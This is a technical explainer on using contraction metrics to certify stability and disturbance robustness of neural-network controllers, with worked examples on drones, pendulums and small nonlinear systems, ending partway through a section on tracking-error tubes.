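# Contraction metrics as robustness certificates for learned control systems

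## Learned controllers and what it means for one to be stable

A contraction metric is a way of measuring the distance between states of a moving system under which any two of its possible motions draw together exponentially fast. By finding one for a machine and its controller, control engineers can prove that the machine returns to its intended course after a push, and calculate how far a persistent push can hold it off that course. Contraction metrics grew out of stability theory, which Aleksandr Lyapunov founded with his 1892 dissertation. Engineers now also use them for controllers that are neural networks, which are formulas with thousands of adjustable numbers that a training program sets by trial and error or from examples. These controllers often perform better than hand-designed ones, but nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they will keep doing so.

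### The parts of a control loop

A small drone that has to follow a path through wind is an example of a control system. Its *state* x is the list of twelve numbers that fixes its condition at one instant, made up of its position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The *control input* u is what the onboard computer can set, here the total thrust and three turning torques. The laws of motion give the rate at which the state changes, dx/dt = f(x, u).

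A controller is a rule u = π(x) that turns the current state into an input. The input changes the state, and the new state goes back into the rule, a cycle called *feedback*. The drone and its controller together form the *closed loop*, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). The *reference trajectory* is the motion the designer wants, given by a target state x\*(t) and the input u\*(t) that would produce it in still air. A path-following controller takes both as extra arguments. A *disturbance* d is a push that the model does not predict, such as wind, and adding it gives dx/dt = f(x, π(x)) + d.

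Al Tasim and Sun (2026), in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, built a controller of this kind for a simulated 2.59-kilogram four-rotor drone. A conventional controller corrects position and velocity errors in proportion to their size. One neural network estimates the wind from the drone's motion, and another adds corrections to the conventional controller's thrust and torques. They trained the second network in mean winds of 3 to 12 metres per second by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score that penalises distance from the path. Over 225 test flights in new winds from the same range, the horizontal tracking error averaged 0.68 metres, against 1.32 metres for the conventional controller alone, and the learned controller did better on every flight.

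### Stability of a single point

The simplest task is hovering, where the target is one fixed state. That state is *stable* if the drone stays within any chosen distance of it, provided it starts close enough. It is *asymptotically stable* if the drone also converges to it. *Exponential stability* also bounds how fast the drone converges. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and λ > 0 such that the distance from the target at time t is at most C·e^(−λt) times the starting distance. With C = 2 and λ = 0.5 per second, a drone that starts one metre from the target is within 10 centimetres after six seconds, though the bound allows it to swing out to nearly two metres on the way.

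Checking this by simulation would mean running every starting state forward forever. Lyapunov's *direct method* avoids that. Find a function V(x), a kind of energy, that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falling along every trajectory; then the target is asymptotically stable. For dx/dt = −x − x³ and V = x², the proof takes one line:

dV/dt = 2x(−x − x³) = −2x² − 2x⁴ ≤ −2V, so |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−t).

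Nobody had to solve the equation of motion. The inequality involves only the state at one instant, and its consequences run over all time.

With several state variables, the usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric *positive definite* matrix, meaning that vᵀPv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. A *matrix inequality* P ≤ Q means that vᵀPv ≤ vᵀQv for every v. For a linear system dx/dt = Ax, V decreases along every trajectory when AᵀP + PA < 0, and standard numerical software finds such a P whenever the system is stable.

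For a nonlinear machine, the inequality usually holds only in part of the state space, say for tilts below 40 degrees, and the proof no longer applies to a trajectory that leaves this part. The proof therefore needs a *forward-invariant region*, a set of states that no trajectory leaves once inside. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) points out that a Lyapunov function V supplies such regions automatically. Since V cannot rise, a trajectory that starts where V ≤ c stays there. The designer has to pick c small enough that the inequality holds throughout the set where V ≤ c.

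### From one point to every pair of trajectories

Following a path in wind differs from hovering in still air because the target moves and the wind shifts the state in which the forces balance, so a stability proof for one point may not carry over. *Pitfalls of Guaranteeing Asymptotic Stability in LPV Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Koelewijn, Sales Mazzoccante and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to work by hand, with numbers chosen to expose the problem. The system is dx/dt = −x − x³ + u + d, and x should settle at a value r. The controller keeps a running total z of the error, dz/dt = r − x, and sets u = (r − x) + (5 + 2x²)z.

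With r = 0 and d = 0 they find a quadratic Lyapunov function, valid for |x| ≤ 3, so the origin is exponentially stable. Integrating the error is also the textbook remedy for a constant disturbance, since the integral keeps growing until it cancels the disturbance. In their simulations with r = 0.5, the effects of small constant disturbances do die out. But with d = −7 or d = −8, x oscillates around the target forever, while staying within the range |x| ≤ 3 that the design covered.

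The *Jacobian*, the matrix of partial derivatives of the right-hand side with respect to the state, shows why. It governs how small displacements grow or shrink near a given state. The disturbance moves the balance point to x = 0.5, z = (0.625 − d)/5.5. Small displacements around that point spiral inward if the top-left entry of the Jacobian, −2.75 + 2z, is negative, and outward if it is positive. The entry is −0.34 for d = −6, +0.02 for d = −7, and +0.39 for d = −8, so the balance point becomes unstable as d falls below about −6.9. The Lyapunov function for the origin does not show this, because the disturbed system no longer rests at the origin.

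A linear system cannot behave this way, since its Jacobian is the same everywhere. Koelewijn, Tóth and Nijmeijer (2019), in *Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems based on Incremental Stability*, trace the mistake to a habit carried over from linear design, where good behaviour about the origin implies good behaviour about every other operating point. They recommend a stronger property. In simulations of a Duffing oscillator (a mass on a spring whose stiffness changes as it stretches), a controller designed for that property tracked references and rejected disturbances better than one designed the usual way.

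The property is incremental stability, and its exponential version is the one that contraction metrics prove. A system has *incremental exponential stability* if any two trajectories x₁ and x₂ under the same input satisfy

|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ C·e^(−λt)·|x₁(0) − x₂(0)|.

The definition in *Incremental analysis of nonlinear systems with efficient methods for piecewise-affine systems* (2016) applies to a specified region of starting states and class of inputs. A drone might have the property for moderate tilts and winds under 12 metres per second but lose it outside those limits. When one of the two trajectories is a resting point, the definition reduces to ordinary exponential stability of that point, as *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis* (2012) notes. The loop with d = −8 fails the definition because two of its trajectories, resting at the balance point and cycling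 endlessly around it, never converge.

In path following, x₁ is the drone's actual motion and x₂ is the reference. If the controller applies exactly u\* when the drone is on the path, the reference is itself a trajectory of the closed loop. One proof then covers convergence to every feasible path within the region, so the designer does not need a new Lyapunov function for each route.

### What a good test record leaves open

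All these definitions concern every state in a region, and so infinitely many states, but training and testing visit only finitely many. Davydov (2025) writes in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* that penalising instability at sampled states typically gives no guarantee away from those samples.

Al Tasim and Sun also flew their learned controller, unchanged, in winds of 13 to 15 metres per second, stronger than any it had trained in. Over 90 flights its error averaged 1.30 metres and never exceeded 3.8 metres. The conventional controller's error averaged 5.19 metres and was 47 metres on its worst flight. This is good evidence for the learned controller, but the conventional controller had also done well in weaker winds. Its average error was 0.65 metres at 4 metres per second and 1.48 metres at 10, and few people would have predicted a 47-metre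 error at 15 from those figures. Ninety flights cannot rule out a similar sudden failure of the learned controller at 18 metres per second, or at 11 with an unlucky gust in mid-turn.

Other recent tests have the same limit. In *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026), a learned correction cuts the steady wind error by 47.9 per cent at a wind speed 30 per cent above the training ceiling. As the paper notes, this is a single test point, in simulation, with constant wind. *GustPilot* (2026) tests a real 50-gram drone in fan-made wind of up to 7 metres per second, which removes the doubt about the simulator's accuracy but still covers only a finite number of flights.

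A *Lipschitz constant* limits how much a function can change between a tested state and its neighbours. If the constant is L, the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, use this to bound the error of a network that imitates a trusted controller. At distance r from the training data, the error is at most the worst error on the data plus (L₁ + L₂)r, where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the network and the controller. Suppose the network matches the trusted thrust to within 0.1 newtons on the data, and both constants are 5 newtons per metre per second. At a velocity half a metre per second from anything in the data, the bound is 5.1 newtons, a fifth of the weight of a 2.59-kilogram drone. The true error may be far smaller, but one cannot tell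 from the data alone.

A *certificate* is a mathematical object, such as a Lyapunov function or a contraction metric, that comes with inequalities on the state. If those inequalities hold throughout a region, the stability property holds for every trajectory that stays there. For a contraction metric, the main inequality is the contraction condition, a matrix inequality that links the metric to the closed-loop Jacobian. The proof does not require understanding how the network produces its outputs. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses this approach because learned controllers do not come with such guarantees.

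### Existence, discovery and checking

When people say that a system "has a certificate," they may mean that one exists, that someone has found one, or that someone has checked it over the whole region.

Tsukamoto and colleagues prove that contraction metrics are complete, meaning that if all trajectories of a smooth system converge to one another exponentially, then some contraction metric exists, but knowing this does not produce the metric. In their example, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₁². The function V = x₁² + x₂² satisfies dV/dt = −2V, so the origin is exponentially stable. The same squared distance fails as a contraction metric for pairs of trajectories. Two trajectories that start at x₂ = 3, with a tiny gap between their values of x₁, drift apart until the gap is about two and a half times its original size, and only then converge. Since all pairs that start in a bounded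 disc around the origin eventually converge in this way, a suitable metric does exist there. An engineer whose first candidate metric fails has therefore learned little about the system.

Dawson and colleagues describe finding a certificate as a search, within a chosen family of functions, for one that satisfies the inequalities at every state. If the family is too limited, for instance low-degree polynomials, the search fails even when a certificate exists. Neural networks form a much richer family, but training scores a candidate by how badly it violates the inequalities at sampled states only. According to Dawson and colleagues, the absence of violations at those states is only statistical evidence that the certificate is valid.

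Checking proves that the contraction inequality holds throughout a region, not only at the sampled points. Davydov did this for a pendulum balanced upright by a small neural network, with a second network as the metric. The computation proves the inequality for every angle up to about 160 degrees either side of upright and every angular speed up to 5.33 radians per second. The result applies to a trajectory only while it stays inside that box, so a full guarantee also needs a forward-invariant region within the box. The difficulty of checking grows steeply with the number of state variables, which is two for the pendulum and twelve for the drone.

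### What robustness covers

In this field, *robustness* means only that if the disturbance to a system never exceeds a stated size, the tracking error never exceeds a size that one can calculate. The disturbance may be wind, model error (the real drag on the drone differs from the formula in f), or learning error (the network's output differs from that of the controller for which the proof holds). One theory handles all of these because each can enter the equation as an added term in dx/dt. As the loop with d = −7 showed, stability of the reference without disturbances does not guarantee robustness.

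The guarantee holds only for disturbances up to the stated size, so a proof for winds up to 12 metres per second does not cover a gust of 20. It also holds only for the modelled machine. Dawson and colleagues list the ways in which hardware departs from the model: errors in the estimated state, delays between measurement and action, and motors that reach their limits. A designer can include some of these in the analysis, but the proof does not cover any that are left out. The error bound may also be too large for the setting, since a certified limit of four metres is useful over open fields but not in a corridor. Even perfect tracking does not prevent a collision if the planned path runs through an obstacle.

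## How a contraction metric proves that trajectories converge

The contraction condition is an inequality that applies to each state separately, but it limits the distance between trajectories even when they start far apart. The proof first considers two trajectories that start at almost the same state, so the gap between them obeys a linear equation. It then connects distant trajectories through a chain of trajectories, each close to the next.

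### A tiny displacement

Take a closed loop dx/dt = f(x) and two trajectories whose states differ by a tiny displacement δ. Their velocities differ by f(x + δ) − f(x), which for small δ is A(x)δ, where A is the Jacobian of f. So the displacement obeys a linear equation whose matrix changes as the state moves:

dδ/dt = A(x(t))δ.

The ordinary squared length |δ|² of a displacement δ changes at the rate δᵀ(A + Aᵀ)δ. If this rate were negative for every nonzero δ at every state, all neighbouring trajectories would move closer together, and the convergence proof would be nearly complete. But in many stable systems, some displacements grow for a while before they shrink.

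The way round this is to measure displacements differently. A *contraction metric* M(x) is a symmetric positive definite matrix, which may vary with the state, and the squared length of δ under it is δᵀM(x)δ. With M = I this is the ordinary squared length. With M = diag(12, 1), the matrix with 12 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a displacement in the first coordinate counts √12, or about 3.5, times as much as an equal displacement in the second. By the product rule,

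d/dt (δᵀMδ) = δᵀ(dM/dt + AᵀM + MA)δ.

The terms AᵀM and MA come from the change in δ. The term dM/dt comes from the state moving to places where the metric differs, and each of its entries is the gradient of the matching entry of M times the velocity f(x). Everything in the bracket therefore depends only on the present state. The *contraction condition* is

dM/dt + AᵀM + MA + 2λM ≤ 0.

Where the contraction condition holds, δᵀMδ falls at a rate of at least 2λ times its own value, so after a time t it is at most e^(−2λt) times its initial value. The length of δ is the square root of this quantity, so it shrinks at a rate of at least λ, the *contraction rate*.

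Getting back to ordinary distance takes two *metric bounds*, constants a and b with aI ≤ M(x) ≤ bI throughout the region. The squared length under M is at least a|δ|² at time t and at most b|δ|² at time 0, so

|δ(t)| ≤ √(b/a)·e^(−λt)·|δ(0)|.

The *overshoot factor* √(b/a) bounds how many times its initial value the ordinary distance can reach before it shrinks. Multiplying M by a positive constant changes neither the contraction condition nor this factor.

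One can also write M as ΘᵀΘ, so δᵀMδ is the ordinary squared length of Θδ. A metric therefore amounts to a change of coordinates for small displacements, and Θ can stretch and turn them differently at each state. Θ need not come from a change of coordinates for the states themselves, which gives the designer much more freedom.

The derivation also holds when f depends on time, so it covers a controller that follows a moving reference. Trajectories can converge to each other without settling anywhere. In Tsukamoto and colleagues' example, dx/dt = −x + e^t, the metric M = 1 satisfies the condition with rate 1. Every solution grows without limit, but the distance between any two shrinks as e^(−t).

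### Joining distant trajectories

Now take two starting states x₀ and x₁ that are not close, and draw a path between them. Let every point of the path move with the system. At a later time the points form a new path, whose ends are the two trajectories of interest. Neighbouring points on it differ by a tiny displacement, and each such displacement shrinks under M at rate λ. The length of the whole path is the sum of these small lengths, more exactly the integral

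L(t) = ∫₀¹ √(cₛᵀM(c)cₛ) ds,

where c(t, s) is the position at time t of the point with label s, and cₛ is its derivative with respect to s. Hence L(t) ≤ e^(−λt)L(0).

The distance between the ends cannot exceed the length of the path, so √a·|x₁(t) − x₀(t)| ≤ L(t). If the starting path is a straight line, L(0) ≤ √b·|x₁(0) − x₀(0)|. Together these give

|x₁(t) − x₀(t)| ≤ √(b/a)·e^(−λt)·|x₁(0) − x₀(0)|,

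which is incremental exponential stability with C = √(b/a). If one instead starts from the *geodesic*, the shortest path when M measures length, and keeps measuring distance by M, the overshoot factor disappears: that distance shrinks by e^(−λt) from the start. So the overshoot factor is entirely a cost of translating the result back into metres and radians.

A digital controller acts in steps, x(k+1) = f(x(k)), and there a displacement δ becomes Aδ after one step. The condition compares its length before and after:

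AᵀM(x(k+1))A ≤ α²M(x(k)), with 0 < α < 1.

In discrete time, the metric at the new state replaces dM/dt. After k steps, the distance between two trajectories is at most √(b/a)·α^k times their starting distance. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, a contraction rate of 0.4 per second corresponds to an α of about 0.992.

### Krasovskii, Lewis and the 1998 paper

With M = I the condition becomes A + Aᵀ + 2λI ≤ 0. Long before 1998, Krasovskii used a version of this requirement, that the symmetric part of the Jacobian be negative definite, to prove that an equilibrium is stable. In a 1998 paper, Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine allowed the metric to vary with state and time and applied the idea to pairs of trajectories. Control engineers usually cite that paper for the contraction condition. Lohmiller's doctoral thesis on the same work, *Contraction analysis of nonlinear systems*,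 describes the results as generalising both Krasovskii's theorem and the eigenvalue analysis of linear systems.

Much of the mathematics predates the 1998 paper. In *Some ancestors of contraction analysis*, Jouffroy traces it to a 1949 paper by D. C. Lewis, who proved that any two solutions approach each other under a similar condition, for a wider class of metrics than the quadratic ones used here. Seifert in 1958 and Opial in 1960 reached related results, apparently without knowing of Lewis's work, which Seifert soon acknowledged in a note. Aminzare and Sontag (2014) also list Demidovich and Yoshizawa as independent discoverers. In Jouffroy's judgement, Lewis already had most of the results, and the 1998 paper differs in its emphasis on the equation for δ itself. That equation is linear, so engineers can apply the tools they already use for linear systems that change with time.

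### The converse

Lohmiller and Slotine also proved the converse, by constructing a contraction metric for any system whose small displacements shrink exponentially. Suppose every small displacement satisfies |δ(t)|² ≤ k·e^(−2βt)·|δ(0)|². Start with M = kI and let M evolve along each trajectory by dM/dt = −2βM − MA − AᵀM, so that the contraction condition holds with equality at rate β. Then δᵀMδ = k·e^(−2βt)·|δ(0)|², which is at least |δ(t)|² by assumption, so M ≥ I.

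The lower bound is secure, but this M can grow forever. For dx/dt = −2x with k = 1 and β = 1 it is e^(2t), which has no upper bound b. A standard formula avoids the growth at the cost of a slightly lower rate μ < β:

M(x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(2μτ) Φ(τ, x)ᵀΦ(τ, x) dτ,

where Φ(τ, x) is the matrix that turns a displacement at x into what it becomes τ seconds later. The squared length of δ is now a weighted total of all its future squared lengths. As time passes the early part drops out of the total, which is why it decays at a rate of at least 2μ. The upper bound is b = k/(2(β − μ)), and a positive lower bound exists if the Jacobian is bounded. As μ approaches β, this b goes to infinity. Evaluating the formula would require knowing how every displacement evolves for all time, which is the knowledge a certificate is meant to replace.

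### The states in between

Like a Lyapunov inequality, the contraction condition usually holds only in part of the state space. The path argument uses it at every point of the moving path at all times, not only at the endpoints. Simpson-Porco and Bullo, in *Contraction Theory on Riemannian Manifolds*, complain that the literature is often unclear about which assumptions the main result needs.

The contraction condition can hold at every state two trajectories visit even though they don't converge. The system dx/dt = x − x³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1, and its Jacobian is 1 − 3x². Wherever |x| ≥ 0.8, the Jacobian is at most −0.92, so M = 1 satisfies the condition there with rate 0.92. No trajectory leaves that set, but one that starts at 0.8 goes to 1 and one that starts at −0.8 goes to −1. Any path between them crosses x = 0, where the Jacobian is 1 and the condition fails. An engineer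 who tested the condition only at states the system occupies after it has settled would find no violation.

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, gives the exact requirement. Some path between the two starting states must lie in the region and stay there as the flow carries it forward, for as long as the bound is to hold. A convex forward-invariant region is enough, because convexity puts the straight line between the two states inside the region and forward invariance keeps all of its points there.

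Simpson-Porco and Bullo's theorem replaces convexity with the weaker condition that any two states are connected by a path inside the region that is at most K times as long as the distance between them under M. The bound is then multiplied by K. In a U-shaped region where the path inside may be up to three times the direct distance, K would be 3. The theorem also requires solutions to exist for all time, which they always do in a closed, bounded, forward-invariant region.

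In path following, the reference is known in advance, so convergence can be proved without requiring the whole region to be forward-invariant. Lohmiller and Slotine's original theorem, as Jouffroy restates it, says that if a ball of constant radius under M around a given trajectory stays inside the region at all times, every trajectory that starts in the ball stays there and converges to the given one. For example, if the reference never comes within 1.5 units of the region's edge and the overshoot factor is 3, the theorem covers every start within 0.5 units of the reference. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* also omits forward invariance from its definition of a contraction region. The distance bound then holds for two trajectories as long as both of them and a shortest path between them stay inside the region.

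When f does not depend on time, a closed forward-invariant region that satisfies these conditions contains exactly one equilibrium, and every trajectory in the region converges to it exponentially. Proving this does not require knowing where the equilibrium is. With a constant metric, adding a steady push d to f does not change the contraction condition, because dM/dt is still zero and the Jacobian stays the same. A steady wind can therefore move the equilibrium of such a loop, but as long as the region stays forward-invariant, it cannot start the kind of endless oscillation that Koelewijn and colleagues found at d = −8.

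Some regions cannot be made contracting by any controller. A contracting system shrinks its whole region towards a point, and a complete sphere cannot be shrunk to a point within itself. Simpson-Porco and Bullo note that for this reason no system contracts globally on a closed and bounded space like the sphere. The direction of a drone's thrust axis is a point on a sphere, so a contraction certificate can never cover all directions. *A Global Coordinate-Free Approach to Invariant Contraction on Homogeneous Manifolds* (2024) gives the stronger result that, under the usual notion of distance on the sphere, no contraction region can contain even one great circle, which is the path the thrust axis follows in a full flip.

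### A system small enough to check by hand

Preciado tests a method for verifying trained metrics on an example whose answer is known beforehand:

dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −(x₂ − x₁²), for |x₁| ≤ 2.

The system's Jacobian has rows (−1, 0) and (2x₁, −1). Both eigenvalues are −1 at every state, but the distance between two trajectories can still grow at first, because a displacement in x₁ feeds into x₂ through the entry 2x₁. The trajectories that start at (2, 1) and (1.8, 0.9) are 0.22 apart at the start, 0.27 apart after half a second, and 0.006 apart after five seconds.

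With the identity metric, the left side of the contraction condition has rows (−2 + 2λ, 2x₁) and (2x₁, −2 + 2λ), with eigenvalues −2 + 2λ ± 2|x₁|. At a target rate of λ = 0.4, the larger eigenvalue is positive when |x₁| > 0.6. The identity metric therefore satisfies the condition only in the strip |x₁| ≤ 0.6, where it gives an overshoot factor of 1, the smallest possible. Outside the strip it does not satisfy the condition, although the system's trajectories still converge.

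A constant metric with unequal weights can satisfy the condition. With M = diag(12, 1), the left side becomes the matrix with rows (−14.4, 2x₁) and (2x₁, −1.2). Its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant, 17.28 − 4x₁², is still 1.28 at |x₁| = 2, so the condition holds throughout the strip. The metric bounds are a = 1 and b = 12, which give an overshoot factor of √12, about 3.5. The extra weight on x₁ works because a displacement in x₁ already adds a lot to the total length at the start, so the total still falls when part of the displacement moves into x₂.

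In the coordinates z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ + x₁², the system is dz/dt = −z. Let J be the Jacobian of this change of coordinates, with rows (1, 0) and (2x₁, 1). The metric M = JᵀJ varies with the state and measures displacements in x by their length in z. It satisfies the contraction condition with equality at λ = 1. Without the dM/dt term, the left side would have rows (8x₁², 2x₁) and (2x₁, 0), which violates the inequality wherever x₁ is not zero. The determinant of M is always 1 and its trace reaches 18 at |x₁| = 2, so its eigenvalues there are 17.9 and 0.056, and the overshoot factor is about 18.

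The system has an explicit solution, so we can also calculate the smallest constant C that holds at each rate and compare it with the certified factor.

| Metric | Where the condition holds | Rate λ | Certified overshoot factor | Smallest true C at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | \|x₁\| ≤ 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| diag(12, 1) | \|x₁\| ≤ 2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| JᵀJ | \|x₁\| ≤ 2 | 1 | 17.9 | 4.2 |

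The distance between two trajectories in the strip |x₁| ≤ 2 never exceeds 1.25 times its starting value. The two metrics valid on the whole strip, diag(12, 1) and JᵀJ, both greatly overstate this maximum, and JᵀJ, which has the higher contraction rate, overstates it more. diag(12, 1) gives the tighter bound for the first 2.7 seconds, and JᵀJ does afterwards. An engineer can compute both bounds and use the smaller one at each moment.

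Among constant metrics, too, a faster certified rate comes with a larger overshoot factor. A metric diag(p, 1) proves rate λ on the strip when p is at least 4/(1 − λ)², so the overshoot factor is at least 2/(1 − λ). That is 3.3 at a rate of 0.4, 10 at 0.8 and 20 at 0.9, and the last is larger than the factor for JᵀJ at rate 1. No constant metric, diagonal or not, proves rate 1. A designer who optimizes only the certified rate may therefore get a bound that is useless for the first few seconds. The overshoot factor also multiplies the error bound under disturbances.

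The proof needs bounds on the metric as well as the contraction inequality. JᵀJ satisfies the contraction condition at every state in the plane, but its largest eigenvalue and the overshoot factor both grow without limit as |x₁| does, so no finite C works for the whole plane.

### Why the box is the wrong region

Preciado sets the example on the box where |x₁| and |x₂| are both at most 2. The contraction condition holds throughout that box, and a computer can check it there. But at the corner (2, 2) the velocity of x₂ is −(2 − 4) = 2, so the trajectory leaves through the top. It rises to x₂ = 2.25 and re-enters the box after about 0.7 seconds. Trajectories leave from every point on the top edge where |x₁| is above 1.41. The box is convex but not forward-invariant, so checking the contraction condition inside it does not by itself bound the distance between two trajectories.

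This is easy to fix here. The condition involves only x₁, so it holds on the whole strip |x₁| ≤ 2. The strip is convex, and it is forward-invariant because |x₁| always shrinks. The distance bound therefore applies to every pair of trajectories that starts in the strip, including every pair that starts in the box. If the condition did depend on x₂, one could instead use a taller box, with x₂ between −2 and 4. The velocity points inwards or along the edge everywhere on that box's boundary, so no trajectory leaves it.

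The argument starts from straight paths because geodesics of the metric can leave a convex region. Under JᵀJ, for example, the shortest path between the top corners (−2, 2) and (2, 2) is a straight line in the z coordinates, which is the arc x₂ = 6 − x₁² in the original coordinates. The arc rises to x₂ = 6, far outside the box. Its length under the metric is 4, compared with 9.3 for the path that is straight in the original coordinates. A proof that starts from geodesics therefore has to check separately that they stay in the region.

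### Combining contracting parts

The weight 12 in diag(12, 1) is an instance of a general recipe. In the example x₁ evolves on its own and drives x₂, and each part by itself contracts at rate 1. Such a chain is a *cascade*. Suppose the driving part contracts at rate λ₁ and the driven part at rate λ₂. Let r₁ and r₂ be the lengths of a displacement in the two parts, each under its own metric, and suppose the driving part adds at most g·r₁ to the growth rate of r₂. For the weighted total V = p·r₁² + r₂²,

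dV/dt ≤ −2pλ₁r₁² − 2λ₂r₂² + 2g·r₁r₂.

The right side is at most −2λV whenever p ≥ g²/(4(λ₁ − λ)(λ₂ − λ)). With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, g = 4 and λ = 0.4, this requires p ≥ 11.1, so p = 12 is enough.

If g is finite, a large enough p gives any contraction rate below both λ₁ and λ₂, so a cascade of contracting parts contracts. Simpson-Porco and Bullo prove this for closed and bounded regions, where g is automatically finite. The larger weight also increases the overshoot factor, so an engineer can certify a long chain one stage at a time and still end up with a very loose bound for the whole chain.

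For example, a common controller for robot arms combines the errors in joint position and velocity into one signal, s = de/dt + Λe, where e is the position error and Λ is a positive definite matrix. It sets the torques so that s obeys H(q)·ds/dt + (C + K)s = 0, where q is the vector of joint angles, H is the arm's inertia matrix, C is a matrix of velocity-dependent forces and K is the damping that the controller adds. As Tsukamoto and colleagues show, sᵀHs then changes at the rate −2sᵀKs, because the contributions of dH/dt and C cancel. The inertia matrix is therefore a contraction metric, so there is no need to search for one. The contraction rate is at least the smallest eigenvalue of K divided by the largest eigenvalue of H. The position error obeys de/dt = −Λe + s, so s drives e in a cascade.

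This proof treats the arm's actual motion inside H and C as a given signal, which keeps the equation for s linear. Tsukamoto and colleagues call the method *partial contraction*. It proves that the arm's motion converges to the reference, but not that any two motions of the arm converge to each other.

In a feedback connection, unlike a cascade, each part can amplify the other's displacements. If the two couplings are at most g₁₂ and g₂₁, the combined system contracts when g₁₂g₂₁ < λ₁λ₂. This is a *small-gain condition*, and Simpson-Porco and Bullo prove a version of it for contracting systems. The system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 2x₁ violates the condition. Each part alone contracts at rate 1, but trajectories of the combined system can diverge as e^t. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the last coupling is −2 instead of 2, the two cross terms cancel and the combined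 system contracts at rate 1. Tabareau and Slotine (2006), in *Notes on Contraction Theory*, derive further rules for combining systems, with models of biological systems in mind.

If f₁ and f₂ both contract under the same metric M, their sum does too, and the rates add, because the terms dM/dt and AᵀM + MA are linear in f. Similarly, if the input enters the dynamics linearly and two controllers each give a closed loop that contracts under M, then any weighted average of the controllers with constant weights does too. This argument fails when the two metrics differ, so a blend of two individually certified controllers has no guarantee of contraction.

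### Contraction in other norms

Under a metric M, the displacements of length 1 at each state form an ellipsoid. Nothing in the idea of contraction requires that shape. *A Global Coordinate-Free Approach to Invariant Contraction on Homogeneous Manifolds* describes a second main approach, which fixes some norm on the state space and bounds the *logarithmic norm* of the Jacobian,

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0.

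The number μ(A) is the fastest relative rate at which any displacement δ can grow under dδ/dt = Aδ, measured in that norm. If μ(A(x)) ≤ −λ throughout a convex forward-invariant region, the distance between any two trajectories in that norm shrinks exponentially at rate λ or faster, with no overshoot. For the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, which gives Krasovskii's condition again.

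For the norm that takes the largest absolute coordinate, μ(A) can be computed without eigenvalues by adding to each diagonal entry the absolute values of the other entries in its row, then taking the largest result. In the worked system, rescaling the first coordinate to w·x₁ changes the rows of the Jacobian to (−1, 0) and (2x₁/w, −1), so μ is −1 + 2|x₁|/w. A rate of 0.4 on the strip |x₁| ≤ 2 therefore requires w = 6.7. The overshoot factor in ordinary distance is then about 6.7, nearly twice that of diag(12, 1). But the check takes only one addition, and the result bounds each coordinate separately, which is useful when a machine's constraints apply to single variables.

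Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo gave a unified theory of contraction for general norms in 2022. Davydov and Bullo (2024) explain that contraction in any norm has two equivalent tests, one on the Jacobian and one on f itself. In the Euclidean norm, the test on f is (x − y)ᵀ(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ −λ|x − y|² for every pair of states x and y in the region. There is more to check than with the Jacobian test, which applies to single states, but the test on f needs no derivatives. This helps with the many neural networks whose output has kinks where the Jacobian does not exist.

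## Error bounds under disturbances, model error and learning error

The distance bounds so far compare two trajectories of the same system. A drone in wind obeys dx/dt = f(x) + d while its reference obeys dx/dt = f(x), so the gap between them may not close, but it stays bounded if d is bounded. Contraction shrinks the gap at a speed proportional to its size, while the disturbance d widens it at a bounded speed, so the gap stops growing when the two speeds are equal.

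### The tube around the reference

Let R be the geodesic distance under M between the reference x\*(t) and the actual state x(t), and suppose that |d| never exceeds ε. Over a short time h, imagine that both states move without any disturbance. Contraction then reduces their distance to at most e^(−λh)R. The disturbance shifts the actual state by a further h·d, roughly, and since M ≤ bI the length of that shift under M is at most √b·ε·h. Adding the two and letting h go to zero gives

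R′ ≤ −λR + √b·ε.

The right side is negative whenever R is above √b·ε/λ. Solving the inequality and dividing by √a gives the bound in ordinary distance:

|x(t) − x\*(t)| ≤ (R(0)/√a)·e^(−λt) + √(b/a)·(ε/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt)).

The states within this distance of the reference form a *tube*, whose radius tends to √(b/a)·ε/λ. The argument is valid as long as the geodesic between the two states stays in the region where the contraction condition holds.

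Tsukamoto and colleagues prove this bound in their tutorial. Sun, Jha and Fan (2020), in *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric*, prove the same bound for a neural controller and a neural metric trained together. Their theorem assumes that the contraction condition holds for every combination of state, reference state and reference input in the region, but training does not establish this.

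The inequality for R also holds with the current disturbance size |d(t)| in place of ε, so a disturbance that briefly exceeds ε adds only a limited amount to R. A gust that exceeds ε by 0.5 for 0.2 seconds adds at most 0.1·√b, and this addition then decays at rate λ. For a digital controller that shrinks distances by a factor α per step, Tsukamoto and colleagues show that the radius tends to √(b/a)·ε/(1 − α), where ε now limits how far the disturbance can shift the state in one step.

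### A faster rate can give a wider tube

The radius depends on the certificate only through √(b/a)/λ, which we can call its *gain*. For the two-state system of the previous section, the gain is 8.7 for the constant metric diag(12, 1) at rate 0.4 and 17.9 for JᵀJ at rate 1. With ε = 0.05, the tube radius tends to 0.43 for the constant metric and 0.90 for JᵀJ, so JᵀJ gives a tube about twice as wide despite its higher certified rate.

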